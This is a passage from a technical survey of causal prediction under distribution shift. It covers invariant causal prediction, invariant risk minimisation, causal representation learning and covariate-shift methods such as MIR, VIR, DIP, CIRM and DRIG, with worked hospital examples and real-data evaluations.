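In a simulation of the system above, the spread of ε₂ varied across 1,000 environments while the other noise variances stayed fixed. X₂ predicted Y better than X₁ did, but less stably. As α approached 1, the coefficients approached the causal values of 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂.

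This recovery depends on different interventions from those that invariant causal prediction needs. For coefficients b₁ and b₂, the risk is

(1 − b₁ − b₂)² Var(ε₁) + 2(1 − b₂)² + b₂² Var(ε₂).

If only Var(ε₂) changes in training, equal risks require b₂ = 0, and minimizing the risk then gives b₁ = 1. The method therefore finds the causal predictor, even though invariant causal prediction identifies no cause in this case. If only Var(ε₁) changes, equal risks require b₁ + b₂ = 1, and minimizing the risk gives b₁ = 0.33 and b₂ = 0.67. This predictor has a risk of 0.67 in training, but if a new environment raises Var(ε₂) to 9, its risk rises to 4.2, compared with 2 for the causal predictor. In this second case, invariant causal prediction correctly identifies X₁ as the only certain cause but cannot determine its coefficient.

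Eastwood and colleagues generalize from such cases. When there are no hidden confounders, only the effects of Y generally need interventions, and the other covariates just have to vary enough for ordinary regression to separate them. For the covariates that do need interventions, they compare several kinds:

- One hard intervention on each is enough if it sets the covariate to a value other than its mean. Some earlier results required two or three.
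- One mean shift on each is enough, as is one change in the noise variance.
- Two different scale interventions on each are enough, but one may not be.

A scale intervention here multiplies the whole variable, not just its noise, so it changes the mechanism. The same work appears as a chapter in Robey's (2024) thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

One rescaling can fail, as the blood marker X = Y + εX shows when Y and εX have variance 1. Suppose a second hospital reports the marker in a different unit, so every reading is half as large. The predictor (2/3)X has a risk of 0.56 in both hospitals, because its coefficient is too large for the first and too small for the second, and the two errors raise the risk equally. The causal predictor ignores the marker and has a risk of 1 in both, so the criterion would choose the coefficient 2/3. A third hospital whose readings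 are twice as large as the first's would reveal the problem, because the risk there would be 1.89. Invariant causal prediction would reject the marker using only the first two hospitals, because the marker's regression coefficient changes from 0.5 to 1.

### Training interventions when a confounder is hidden

The basic version of invariant causal prediction does not work in the running example, X = H + εX and Y = X + 2H + εY. If a second hospital adds independent variation to the dose X, the regression coefficient of Y on X changes, so the subset {X} fails the test. The empty subset fails too, because the variance of Y changes. When every subset fails, the analyst at least learns that an assumption is wrong.

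Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test for such data. It checks whether some coefficient b gives Y − bX the same distribution in every environment. X may be correlated with this residual. They prove that two environments are enough to identify the causal coefficients of any number of covariates if one environment adds independent variation to the covariates in every direction. Unlike instrumental variables regression, the test does not require the means to differ between environments.

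Hard interventions can be less informative under this test. Suppose the second hospital instead assigns doses at random, with mean zero and variance 6. The two options compare as follows:

| Second hospital | Coefficients b for which Y − bX has the same distribution in both hospitals |
|---|---|
| Adds an independent normal draw to each dose | 1 |
| Assigns doses at random, normal with variance 6 | 1 and 0 |
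| Gives everyone a dose of 3 | 1 |

The coefficient 0 passes in the second row because Y happens to have a variance of 11 in both hospitals. The empty subset therefore passes, so the method identifies no cause. The criterion of Eastwood and colleagues would still select the correct coefficient, b = 1, because the residual variance is 5 for b = 1 and 11 for b = 0.

The test is also hard to compute. With hidden confounding, regression no longer gives the right b for each subset, so one has to search for it.

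### What interventions reveal about the graph

Finding the whole graph is a larger task than finding the causes of one outcome. When there are no hidden confounders, hard and soft interventions on the same targets distinguish the same graphs. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu, 2025) credits this result to Yang and others (2018).

Hidden confounders make hard interventions more informative than soft ones. Suppose an anchor A affects X, X affects Y, and a hidden confounder affects both X and Y. The analyst wants to know whether A also affects Y directly, in which case A is not a valid instrument. Zhou and colleagues use the graphs with and without this direct arrow as their main example, with different variable names. After a hard intervention on X, A can affect Y only through the direct arrow, so A and Y are independent exactly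 when that arrow is missing. After a soft intervention, A still affects Y through X, so A and Y are dependent whether or not the direct arrow exists. Conditioning on X doesn't remove this dependence, because it opens the path from A through the hidden confounder to Y.

This limit applies to methods that assume nothing about the form of the equations. If the analyst assumes a linear model, a soft intervention that shifts the variance of X would be enough to detect the direct arrow. Causal Dantzig would give the coefficient β of X, and any remaining correlation between A and Y − βX would reveal the arrow.

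Analysts often do not know which variables an intervention changed. A chemical added to a cell culture, for example, may affect several molecules. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019) shows that not knowing the targets does not enlarge the set of graphs compatible with the data when there are no hidden confounders. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets* (Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can enlarge the set when confounders may be hidden.

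In one example, the distributions of X and Y both differ between two environments. One explanation is that X affects Y, a hidden confounder affects both, and the intervention acted only on X. Another is that Y affects X and the intervention acted on both. Either explanation fits unless the analyst knows that only X received an intervention, in which case the change in Y proves that X affects Y. Similarly, a change in patients' outcomes after a hospital adopts a new dosing policy is weak evidence about the drug if other practices may have changed at the same time.

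Their algorithm adds a node F to the graph for each pair of environments and then works in stages:

1. Connect every pair of nodes, except two F nodes.
2. Remove the edge between two ordinary variables if they are independent given some set of others. Soft interventions leave these independences the same, so any environment will do for this test.
3. Remove the edge between F and a variable if its distribution given some set of other variables is the same in both environments.
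4. Use the missing edges to work out the direction of as many arrows as possible.

With unlimited data, the algorithm provably finds every arrow direction that such comparisons can determine, as long as no independence or equality between environments arises by coincidence.

A more recent method by Turkoglu and colleagues relaxes other assumptions. It allows loops, nonlinear relations and non-Gaussian noise, with soft interventions whose targets are unknown. It fits neural networks to the data by maximum likelihood and estimates the targets along with the graph. In theory, the best fit recovers the true graph or one that the interventions cannot distinguish from it, but the method assumes no hidden confounders.

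### Learning stable features from images

All these methods start with predefined variables. But an image consists of pixels, and no single pixel causes a diagnosis. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) therefore learns the variables too. It splits the predictor into a feature map Φ, which turns the raw input into a few features, and a simple final predictor that uses them. It searches for a Φ that makes the same final predictor optimal in every training environment. Invariant causal prediction is similar, but its feature maps can only select some of the covariates.

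The original guarantee for linear models requires the number of environments to grow in proportion to the number of parameters in Φ. The paper calls this pessimistic and reports that two environments were often enough in experiments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives a sharper condition. If the averages of d unstable features differ between environments, a linear Φ is sure to exclude those features when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, some Φ can include unstable features, satisfy the same requirement and have a lower training risk than the best stable predictor, so the method would select the unstable one.

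Suppose that X-ray images have two unstable features, brightness and tilt, which depend on how each hospital scans its sickest patients. The table shows the average of each feature for patients with the disease. The averages for healthy patients are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

| | Brightness | Tilt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hospital 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hospital 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

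If the spread of both features is the same everywhere, their sum is equally informative in the first two hospitals. A method trained on these two hospitals would use the sum, and would fail in a hospital that scans its sickest patients differently. With the third hospital included, the only weighted combination of the two features that has the same average in all three gives both a weight of zero. Real images may contain hundreds of unstable features, so ruling out every unstable combination is demanding. Since the hospitals differ in how strongly the disease affects each feature, they differ in mechanism, not just in noise.

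A common test with coloured digits has only one main unstable feature, colour. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the two training environments, a red digit has an 80% or 90% chance of being in the lower group, and in the test environment it has a 10% chance. Shape alone gives the right answer 75% of the time. Eastwood and colleagues found that ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 28%. Invariant risk minimisation reached 53% from a random start and 70% when it started from an ordinarily trained network. Their own method reached 53% and 71% from the same two starts, and a network trained on grey digits reached 72%. Two environments were therefore enough to nearly match the grey-digit network, but only when training started from the ordinarily trained network.

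Invariant risk minimization can also fail when there are enough environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies a simple problem with two binary features in which any two environments determine the stable predictors. The practical version of the method can still choose an unstable predictor, because it checks only whether rescaling the prediction would reduce the error, which is a weaker requirement than the original method's.

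### Recovering hidden causal variables

A more ambitious aim is to recover the hidden variables behind the raw inputs, together with the arrows between them. Suppose that the inputs are an unknown linear mixture of the hidden variables, X = GZ, and that these follow the usual model Z = BZ + ε. Then

X = G(I − B)^(-1) ε.

A noise intervention changes only ε and leaves the propagation matrix unchanged, which is convenient for prediction. But this also means that the training data depend on G and B only through the product G(I − B)^(-1), however many noise interventions they contain. Any other matrix B without loops would fit the data equally well with a suitable G, so noise interventions can't reveal the arrows between hidden variables in this model.

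Two hidden variables are enough to compare the kinds of intervention. Let Z₁ = ε₁ and Z₂ = aZ₁ + ε₂. For any number c, an analyst might mistake the mixture Z₂ + cZ₁ for Z₂.

| Intervention on Z₂ | True variable Z₂ | Mixture Z₂ + cZ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| None | aZ₁ + ε₂ | (a + c)Z₁ + ε₂ |
| Noise rescaled by s | aZ₁ + sε₂ | (a + c)Z₁ + sε₂ |
| Coefficient changed to a′ | a′Z₁ + ε₂ | (a′ + c)Z₁ + ε₂ |
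| Hard | W | W + cZ₁ |

In the second and third rows, the mixture behaves just as a real variable would under the same kind of intervention, so an analyst cannot rule it out from the data. After a hard intervention, Z₂ no longer depends on Z₁, but the mixture still does unless c is 0. An analyst who knows that the intervention was hard can therefore distinguish the true variable from the mixture.

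Changing the coefficient does reveal that there is an arrow. Setting c to −a would remove the arrow from the undisturbed model, but an arrow with coefficient a′ − a would then appear after the intervention. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) defines a soft intervention as one that changes every nonzero coefficient in the target's row of the matrix, so a noise intervention does not count as one.

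*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) proves general versions of these results for linear mixtures. They require undisturbed data and one intervention on each hidden variable:

| Interventions | Hidden variables recovered | Graph recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | each up to its scale | completely |
| Soft, general hidden model | each possibly mixed with its ancestors | which variables are ancestors of which |
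| Soft, sufficiently nonlinear hidden model | each possibly mixed with some of its parents | completely |

The scale remains unknown because the data don't determine the units of a hidden variable. In a linear hidden model, the second row can't extend to interventions that change only the noise, for the reason given above.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) proves that the model is not identifiable if even one hidden variable lacks an intervention. It also shows that imperfect interventions can leave both the coefficients and the graph undetermined. But the analyst does not always need to know which variable an intervention targets. In the setting of *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023), once the hidden variables are in causal order, the target of a further intervention is the first variable whose distribution changes.

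Hard interventions on hidden variables may be difficult to arrange, since it is unclear how an experimenter would cut off all the influences on a variable that nobody has yet identified. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) therefore examines which ambiguities are unavoidable without hard interventions.

Some mixing may be harmless for prediction. A linear predictor that uses all the recovered variables can make the same predictions from Z₁ and Z₂ + cZ₁ as from Z₁ and Z₂. The mixing matters if the analyst wants to drop Z₁ because it is unstable, since the recovered version of Z₂ may still contain Z₁.

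### What low regret implies about an agent's knowledge

The results so far concern which interventions allow a learner to find the causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a kind of converse. If an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a wide enough family of interventions, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions alone. An agent here is anything that chooses a decision from its inputs to maximise a known utility, which includes predictors. Its regret in an environment is the highest expected utility possible there minus the expected utility it achieves.

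The family contains every intervention that replaces a variable's value v with f(v) for some function f, and every random mixture of such interventions. The intervention is hard if f is constant and a mean shift if f adds a constant. A random mixture of mean shifts adds noise to the variable, which is a variance shift. The family also includes rescaling a whole variable, as in a gene knock-down. It does not include changes that depend on other variables, such as a guideline that halves doctors' response to severity but leaves the rest of the variation in doses alone. The agent has to cope with interventions on all the variables in the environment, including ones it does not observe.

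The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a fraction p of patients are severely ill, and that treatment gains 3 units of utility for a severe case and loses 1 for a mild one. We tell the agent that with probability q nothing has changed, and that otherwise an intervention has made every case mild. Treating everyone then gains 4pq − 1 on average, so an optimal agent starts to treat when q exceeds 1/(4p). If it switches at q = 0.5, we can infer that p is 0.5. (If p is below a quarter, we would need an intervention that makes every case severe instead.) To learn how much another variable, such as smoking, affects severity, we can repeat this after hard interventions that set that variable to different values.

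For optimal agents, the reconstruction recovers the exact graph and probabilities of all variables that influence the utility, except in finely tuned cases. For agents with small regret, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to regret, and the reconstruction may miss weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximate causal model is enough to achieve low regret. In 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden binary variables, they recovered causal models from agents' decisions and measured how the errors depended on regret.

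Low regret is a stricter requirement than low worst-case risk. In the running example, the causal predictor is minimax for unlimited shifts in X, but its regret is 2 when the shift t is known, because the best predictor is then 2X − t. The best predictor also reveals the causal coefficient, because raising both X and t by 1 raises its prediction by 1. The theorem therefore has little bearing on methods such as anchor regression, which allow some regret in each environment in order to bound the worst-case risk.

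The theorem shows that an agent's decisions across all the interventions contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent stores such a model in any recognisable form. The proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, which includes prediction but excludes most control problems. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the idea to agents that pursue goals in an environment they can change. It finds an exception for myopic agents, which consider only the immediate result of an action, because even an optimal one does not need to learn how its actions change the environment.

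The result also limits what any learning algorithm can achieve from its training data. If an algorithm could guarantee low regret under the whole family, its output would yield an approximate causal model, so the training data must already determine that model. A single joint distribution of X and Y generally does not determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X. When it doesn't, no algorithm can guarantee low regret without further assumptions or data from the new environments.

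## When the outcome causes the covariates, and unlabelled data from new environments

A new hospital can often supply covariates, such as a month of blood tests, long before it can supply the patients' outcomes. Such unlabelled data help most when the outcome causes the covariates. Saengkyongam and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart function from blood-pressure waveforms and may fail at another hospital because the measuring devices differ.

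The choice between noise and hard interventions matters most in anti-causal problems like this one, where the causal predictor uses none of the covariates. Any better predictor depends on the arrows from the outcome to the covariates. Noise interventions on the covariates preserve these arrows, but a hard intervention on every covariate removes them, so the covariates no longer contain any information about the outcome.

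### Estimating shifts without outcomes

Saengkyongam and colleagues use the model

Y = g(U, εY)
X^e = f(Y, U, εX) + δ^e,

where U stands for hidden variables that may affect both the outcome and the covariates. The functions f and g may be curved. Each environment e adds its own random shift δ^e to the covariates, independently of everything else, and does not act on Y or U.

Write F for f(Y, U, εX), and suppose that F and Y have mean zero. The risk of a linear predictor is then

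R_e(b) = E[(Y − bᵀF)²] + bᵀ E[δ^e δ^eᵀ] b.

The first term is the same in every environment, and the cross term vanishes because δ^e is independent of Y and F. The second term does not involve the outcome, and its differences between environments also appear in the covariates. The average of X in an environment equals the average of δ^e, and any difference between two hospitals' covariance matrices for X comes entirely from their shifts. An analyst with outcomes from only one or two hospitals can therefore use covariates from many others to learn which shifts to expect.

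The first of their two methods, mean-based invariant regularisation (MIR), uses the averages. If K is the matrix whose columns are the average covariates in each environment, and Var(K) is the covariance matrix of those averages, MIR minimises

E_tr[(Y − bᵀX)²] + γ bᵀ Var(K) b,

where E_tr averages over the environments with outcomes. The solution is

b = (E_tr[XXᵀ] + γH)^(-1) E_tr[XY], with H = Var(K).

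This is ridge regression with a penalty that is larger in the directions in which hospitals differ more.

The first theorem is that MIR minimises the worst-case risk over environments in which E[δδᵀ] exceeds its average in the labelled environments by at most γ Var(K). This follows from the formula for the risk, because the largest allowed excess adds exactly γ bᵀ Var(K) b to the training risk and no smaller excess adds more.

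In the earlier example, two blood markers each equal the severity of an infection plus independent noise, and the severity and both noise terms have variance 1. Suppose we have recorded outcomes from one hospital without shifts, and only covariates from many others. The average of the first marker varies between hospitals with variance 2, while the average of the second stays the same.

| γ | Coefficients | Shifts in the first marker covered | Risk with no shift | Risk at a shift of 2.83 |
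|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 and 0.33 | none | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.14 and 0.43 | up to 1.41 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 and 0.47 | up to 2.83 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| ∞ | 0 and 0.50 | all | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If every training hospital has outcome data and equal weight, MIR is the same as anchor regression with γ + 1 in place of γ. The average outcome is the same in every hospital here, so a hospital's average residual depends only on its average covariates. Unlike anchor regression, MIR doesn't need outcome data from most hospitals. But it makes the stronger assumption that environments don't act on the outcome, which anchor regression allows.

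### Changes in spread, and how they can cancel

When hospitals differ only in the spread of their covariates, Var(K) is zero. The second method, variance-based invariant regularisation (VIR), has the same closed-form solution but uses

H = average of (G_e − Ḡ)²,

where G_e is the covariance matrix of the covariates in environment e and Ḡ is the average of these matrices. The second theorem has the same form as the first, with this H as the limit on the excess. If the shifts' covariance matrices all have the same eigenvectors, the penalty on each of these directions is proportional to how much its variance varies between environments.

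Saengkyongam and colleagues show that a simpler penalty, on changes in the variance of the prediction bᵀX, can fail. Suppose two uncorrelated covariates have variances 2 and 1 in one hospital, and 1 and 2 in another. With b = (1, 1), the prediction has variance 3 in both, so the simpler penalty is zero. But in a third hospital, where the covariates have variances 3 and 1, the prediction would have variance 4. VIR squares the matrices before it applies b, so an increase in one covariate's variance cannot cancel a decrease in the other's, and its penalty for the same b is 0.5. However, VIR also penalises b = (1, 1) unnecessarily when the two changes always offset each other.

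VIR also depends on the units of measurement, because H contains squared variances. Changing a covariate from grams to milligrams multiplies its own VIR penalty by a million, even after its coefficient has adjusted, but leaves the MIR penalty the same. Analysts should therefore put the covariates on comparable scales before using VIR.

DRIG could do without most of the outcomes here too, since the difference in risk that it penalises is

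bᵀ(E[X^e X^eᵀ] − E[X^0 X^0ᵀ])b.

But DRIG needs a reference environment with the smallest noise, and VIR does not.

Both MIR and VIR extend to images or waveforms if a neural network first turns the raw data into features and the penalty applies to the linear predictor on top. The theorems cover only linear predictors with squared error, and they don't specify how to choose γ. The usual method, leaving out one environment at a time, requires several environments with observed outcomes.

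### Where the proof fails if an arrow is cut

Suppose the new hospital's treatment sets the first marker to an independent draw W with variance 4. The marker would have the same second moment under the largest shift covered at γ = 1, for which the theorem guarantees a risk of at most 0.43. Under the treatment, however, the predictor's actual risk is 0.59.

The argument fails at the claim that E[(Y − bᵀF)²] is the same in every environment. That claim requires the covariates to respond to the outcome as before, but the first marker no longer responds at all. Rewriting the treatment as a shift does not help either, because the shift would depend on how ill the patient is.

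A very large γ would still help, because it removes the first marker from the predictor. It would not help if the treatment acted on the second marker, whose average never varied in training. As γ grows, MIR gives that marker more weight, and its coefficient approaches 0.5.

### Matching the covariates of one new environment

MIR and VIR prepare for hospitals that the analyst has not seen. If the new hospital has already supplied its own covariates, the analyst can adapt to it directly. In the additive model E[XY] is the same everywhere, so the best linear predictor for the new hospital is

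b = E_new[XXᵀ]^(-1) E_tr[XY],

and no worst case is necessary.

Chen and Bühlmann analyse a more common approach, domain invariant projection (DIP), which fits a predictor whose output has the same distribution in the training data and the new data. Neural-network versions match the distributions of learned features. The simplest linear version runs least squares on the training data, constrained so that the average prediction is the same in both environments.

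They compare DIP with other predictors in three small linear models with mean shifts. The anti-causal one is the three-covariate example from earlier, for which Chen and Bühlmann give these equations:

X₁ = Y + ε₁ + a
X₂ = Y + ε₂ + a
X₃ = ε₃ + a
Y = εY

Here a is 1 in training and −1 in the new environment, the covariates' noise has variance 0.1, and the outcome's noise has variance 0.2. In the causal model, Y = X₁ + X₂ + εY, and the averages of X₁ and X₂ fall from 1 to −1. In the third model, the outcome has two effects, one positive and one negative, and the outcome's average also falls from 1 to −1. The table shows the risks in the new environment.

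| Predictor | Covariates cause the outcome | Outcome causes the covariates | Same direction, outcome also shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear predictor | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Causal predictor | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Least squares on training data | 0.20 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| DIP | about 16 | 0.09 | 4.07 |

In the anti-causal model, DIP's coefficients are 2/7, 2/7 and −4/7. The third covariate is unrelated to the outcome, but its negative weight cancels the shift in the other two. DIP does much better than least squares but worse than the correction described earlier, which keeps the old slopes and changes only the constant. The analyst could work out that correction from the average covariates.

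In the causal model, the average outcome falls from 2 to −2 along with its causes. DIP requires the average prediction to stay at 2, so it is wrong by 4 on average. Ordinary least squares already has the right coefficients, so the new covariates do not improve it. Chen and Bühlmann credit Schölkopf and others (2012) with pointing out this difference between causal and anti-causal prediction.

For anti-causal models with mean shifts and no shift in the outcome, Chen and Bühlmann prove that DIP's risk does not depend on the size of the shift, while the risk of least squares grows with the square of that size. DIP has the same risk in the new environment as in training, so the analyst can estimate it without outcomes from the new environment. With several training environments, the analyst can apply DIP to each and keep the predictor with the lowest training risk.

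DIP can lose accuracy because it cannot use the one direction in which the two environments differ. This loss is usually small if there are many covariates and the shift has a random direction. In 100 simulated models with 10 covariates, DIP had a lower risk than least squares in all but two or three.

Matching averages does not correct a variance shift, because the averages already agree. In simulations with variance shifts, versions of DIP that match the spread or the whole distribution did better than least squares. The analyst must therefore know or guess the kind of noise intervention to choose what to match.

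### When the outcome shifts too

DIP fails in the third model because it treats every change in the covariates as a shift in the covariates themselves, even when the outcome caused it. The average of the first covariate falls from 2 to −2, half of it because the outcome fell, so DIP gives this covariate no weight. The average of the second covariate stays at 0 only because the effect of the fall in the outcome and the covariate's own shift cancel out. DIP relies entirely on this covariate and predicts an average outcome of 1 when the true average is −1.

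No method could avoid such errors using the covariates alone. Chen and Bühlmann give the example X = 2Y + εX + a_X, with Y = εY + a_Y, where a_X and a_Y are shifts. If the average of X is 3 in the new environment, the shifts (a_Y, a_X) could be (1.5, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 3). All three give the same distribution of X, but the best prediction for a patient with X = 3 is 1.5, 1 or 0 respectively.

The way out is to find something that responds to the outcome in the same way everywhere. A conditionally invariant component is a combination of covariates whose distribution, given the outcome, is the same in every environment. Finding one requires outcomes from at least two training environments. Chen and Bühlmann's method, conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), then uses it as a stand-in for the missing outcomes:

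1. Use the labelled environments to find a predictor whose average, given the outcome, does not differ between them.
2. Subtract from each covariate the multiple of this predictor that removes the outcome's influence. The remainders no longer move when the outcome shifts.
3. Run least squares on a training environment, as in DIP, but match the averages of the remainders instead of the covariates.

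For example, suppose a blood marker and a temperature score each equal the severity of an infection plus noise, all with variance 1. The analysers that measure the marker differ between hospitals, but the thermometers do not. In the new hospital, the average temperature score is 1 higher than in training and the average marker is 6 higher. Average severity there must be 1 higher, so the analyser accounts for the other 5 units of the marker's increase.

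| Method | Coefficients of marker and temperature | Risk in the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on training data | 0.33 and 0.33 | 2.11 |
| Causal predictor | 0 and 0 | 2.00 |
| DIP | −0.08 and 0.48 | 1.60 |
| CIRM | 0 and 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Least squares with both averages corrected | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.33 |

CIRM still underestimates the change in severity by half, because it multiplies the rise in average temperature by 0.5, as it would for a single patient, whose high reading may be partly noise. An average over thousands of patients contains almost no noise, so the last row attributes the whole rise to severity. In Chen and Bühlmann's theorem, a shift in the outcome adds the square of the shift to DIP's risk but only a fraction of that square to CIRM's. The fraction is small when the covariates predict the outcome well. Chen and Bühlmann also describe ways to remove this remaining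 error with only a small drawback.

If the new hospital's thermometers read 1 unit too high, the same reasoning would lead us to conclude wrongly that its patients were sicker. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the covariates' shifts in the new environment are combinations of those seen in training. In simulations with 20 covariates and 14 training environments, CIRM beat pooled least squares in about 95 of 100 models when half of the covariates never shifted, but in only 64 when all of them could shift.

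### When some covariates are causes and others effects

Many medical records contain both causes of an illness, such as age, and its effects, such as fever. With such data, matching can do harm even after correcting for the outcome's shift, because the outcome should change when its causes do. In an example by Chen and Bühlmann, one covariate determines the outcome exactly and two others are effects of the outcome. The causal predictor has no error in the new environment, while pooled least squares has a risk of 0.1, CIRM 1 and DIP 4.

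Their remedy requires the analyst to know roughly which covariates are upstream of the outcome and which are downstream. The analyst regresses the outcome and the downstream covariates on the upstream ones, applies DIP or CIRM to the residuals, and adds back the part of the outcome predicted from the upstream covariates. The residuals follow an anti-causal model, so the earlier guarantees apply. In 100 simulated models with both kinds of covariates and shifted outcomes, CIRM beat pooled least squares in 64 without this step and in 96 with it. However, the simulation gave the method the true list of causes. The theory also assumes that no hidden confounder links the upstream covariates to the outcome, so it would not cover the running example.

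### Tuning DRIG to the new environment

Shen and colleagues instead use data from the new environment to choose how much robustness DRIG should provide and in which directions. Their methods do not require the outcome to cause the covariates. They suggest the example of a model that predicts the heart rate of intensive-care patients 48 hours after admission. Because outcomes arrive late, a new hospital has many admission records but few outcomes.

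Let G_e be the matrix of second moments of the covariates and the outcome in environment e. DRIG then amounts to least squares with the matrix

J = G_0 + Σ w_e (G_e − G_0),

where w_e is γ times the weight of environment e. If J equals the new environment's own matrix, DRIG gives the best linear predictor there. The first method, DRIG-A, chooses nonnegative w_e that bring J as close as possible to the new data. It compares the covariate entries with the unlabelled cases and the entries that involve the outcome with the labelled ones, and weights the two comparisons by the number of cases. It can also run with no labelled cases at all.

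Take the two hospitals from the running example, where the second adds independent variation with variance 4 to each dose X. E[X²] is 2 in the first and 6 in the second. If it is 12 in a new hospital, DRIG-A without labels sets w to 2.5 and arrives at a coefficient of 1.17. Whether this is right depends on why the doses vary more:

| Reason that E[X²] is 12 | E[XY] | Best coefficient | Lowest risk | Risk of 1.17 |
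|---|---|---|---|---|
| More erratic dosing | 14 | 1.17 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Doses assigned at random | 12 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| More variation in severity, H | 34 | 2.83 | 4.67 | 38.00 |

The unlabelled doses look the same in all three cases. DRIG-A assumes that the new hospital differs from the first in the same way as the second did, but more strongly, and it predicts much worse if the difference is actually due to severity. Outcomes would distinguish the cases because E[XY] differs between them, but DRIG-A could not make full use of them. In J, E[XY] exceeds E[X²] by 2 for every w, so J can match only the first row.

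The second method, DRIG-A+, multiplies the covariates by a matrix Γ_x and the outcome by a number γ_y inside the penalty, so it can change the shape of the robustness set as well as its size. In the example, Γ_x = 1.58 and γ_y = 1.26 would reproduce the moments that determine the coefficient after random assignment, which would give the right coefficient, 1. Shen and colleagues choose Γ_x from the unlabelled cases and use the labelled ones to choose only the single number γ_y. Least squares on the new hospital's data would instead require estimating every covariate's covariance with the outcome, which is hard with few labelled cases.

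They prove that DRIG-A+ has a lower expected risk than such a regression when there is more than one covariate, the new data meet a condition on their variability, and there are enough unlabelled cases and few enough labelled ones. They add that it is not yet clear when the difference is large. Even when the training interventions would let DRIG find the causal coefficients, DRIG-A+ generally does not approach them.

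### What the covariates reveal about each kind of change

With a single covariate, unlabelled data are often not enough to tell a noise intervention from a hard one. In the earlier example with one blood marker, a less precise analyser and a treatment that set the marker at random both raised its variance from 2 to 4, but the best coefficient was 1/4 with the analyser and 0 with the treatment.

Several effects of the same outcome are more informative than one, because the outcome makes them vary together. The table shows how each change would affect the two blood markers from earlier.

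| Change in the new hospital | Averages | Variances | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| Mean shift of 3 in the first marker | 3 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| Variance shift of 2 in the first marker | 0 and 0 | 4 and 2 | 1 |
| First marker set at random, with variance 4 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| First marker responds half as strongly to the infection | 0 and 0 | 1.25 and 2 | 0.5 |
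| Patients more severely ill by 1 on average | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the covariance, so an analyst who looked at each marker separately would miss the difference. An analyst who applied the additive model's formula for the best predictor would also miss it. After the hard intervention, that formula would give coefficients of 1/4 and 1/2, and the resulting predictor would have an apparent risk of 0.25 but an actual risk of 0.75. A predictor that uses only the second marker would have a risk of 0.5.

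An independent shift can never reduce the variance of any combination of the covariates, which gives a simple check for this case. After the hard intervention, the variance of the first marker plus twice the second falls from 14 to 12, so added noise cannot explain the change. The check assumes that the training hospital had no shifts of its own that could have disappeared. A lost covariance might also mean that the new patients are all about equally ill, with noisier markers. A third marker would help rule this out, because it would still covary with the second if only the first had lost its link to the infection.

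Unlabelled data cannot resolve the last row in the same way. If one analyser measures both markers and reads 1 unit too high, the averages, variances and covariance are exactly those of a hospital with sicker patients. The right correction for the analyser error is to subtract 1 from both readings, while for sicker patients it is to raise the average prediction by 1. A few dozen recorded outcomes might be enough to tell which correction is needed.

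## Tests on real data and checks of which assumption holds

Few data sets come with a record of which equations changed. In a physical apparatus or a gene experiment, researchers know which variable they disturbed, but in hospital records they usually see only that the distributions differ. These are the main tests of the methods for noise interventions:

| Data | Training environments | Test environments | Kind of change |
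|---|---|---|---|
| Light tunnel (Saengkyongam and colleagues) | five settings of a coloured light | a sixth setting | mean shift, by design |
| Gene activity (Shen and colleagues) | undisturbed cells, and interventions on each of 10 genes | interventions on 50 other genes | known target, unknown form |
| Heart's stroke volume (Saengkyongam and colleagues) | up to 127 surgical patients | one further patient | unknown, after removal of mean shifts |
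| Heart rate in intensive care (Shen and colleagues) | four US regions | a Boston hospital | unknown |
| Blood tests and organ failure (Londschien and colleagues) | five or six intensive-care databases | another database | unknown |
| Taxi fares (Londschien) | 261 pickup zones in July 2019 | 235 zones in April 2020 | unknown, during the pandemic |

### Interventions that the experimenters chose

The light tunnel is a box with a light source, polarisers and sensors. The task is to predict the brightness of one colour (red, green or blue) from six light sensors. Saengkyongam and colleagues created six environments by changing the range from which they drew the brightness of a second colour. This is a hard intervention on the second colour, but that colour has no causes in the system and is not one of the covariates. It reaches the sensors as extra light, so for the predictor the intervention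 is a mean shift.

The experimenters left out each environment in turn, for all six pairs of colours, and gave the methods outcomes from three, four or five of the training environments. In every case, the error of MIR, which penalises reliance on covariates whose averages vary, was lower than or similar to that of pooled ridge regression, anchor regression and group DRO. Its advantage was largest with outcomes from only three environments, as expected of a method that also learns from unlabelled data. Choosing γ by leaving out one training environment at a time often gave a value close to the best one. These results are good evidence that MIR works when its assumptions hold, but the experimenters built the environments to satisfy them.

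The gene data are a harder test. Shen and colleagues used the ten most active genes in a large screen of human cells, with one gene as the outcome and the other nine as covariates. The training data contained 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten interventional environments, one for each gene, with 100 to 500 cells each. Each test environment came from an intervention on a gene outside the ten. Even if such an intervention silences its target completely, it can affect the ten observed genes through a change in their noise, provided that the other equations stay the same.

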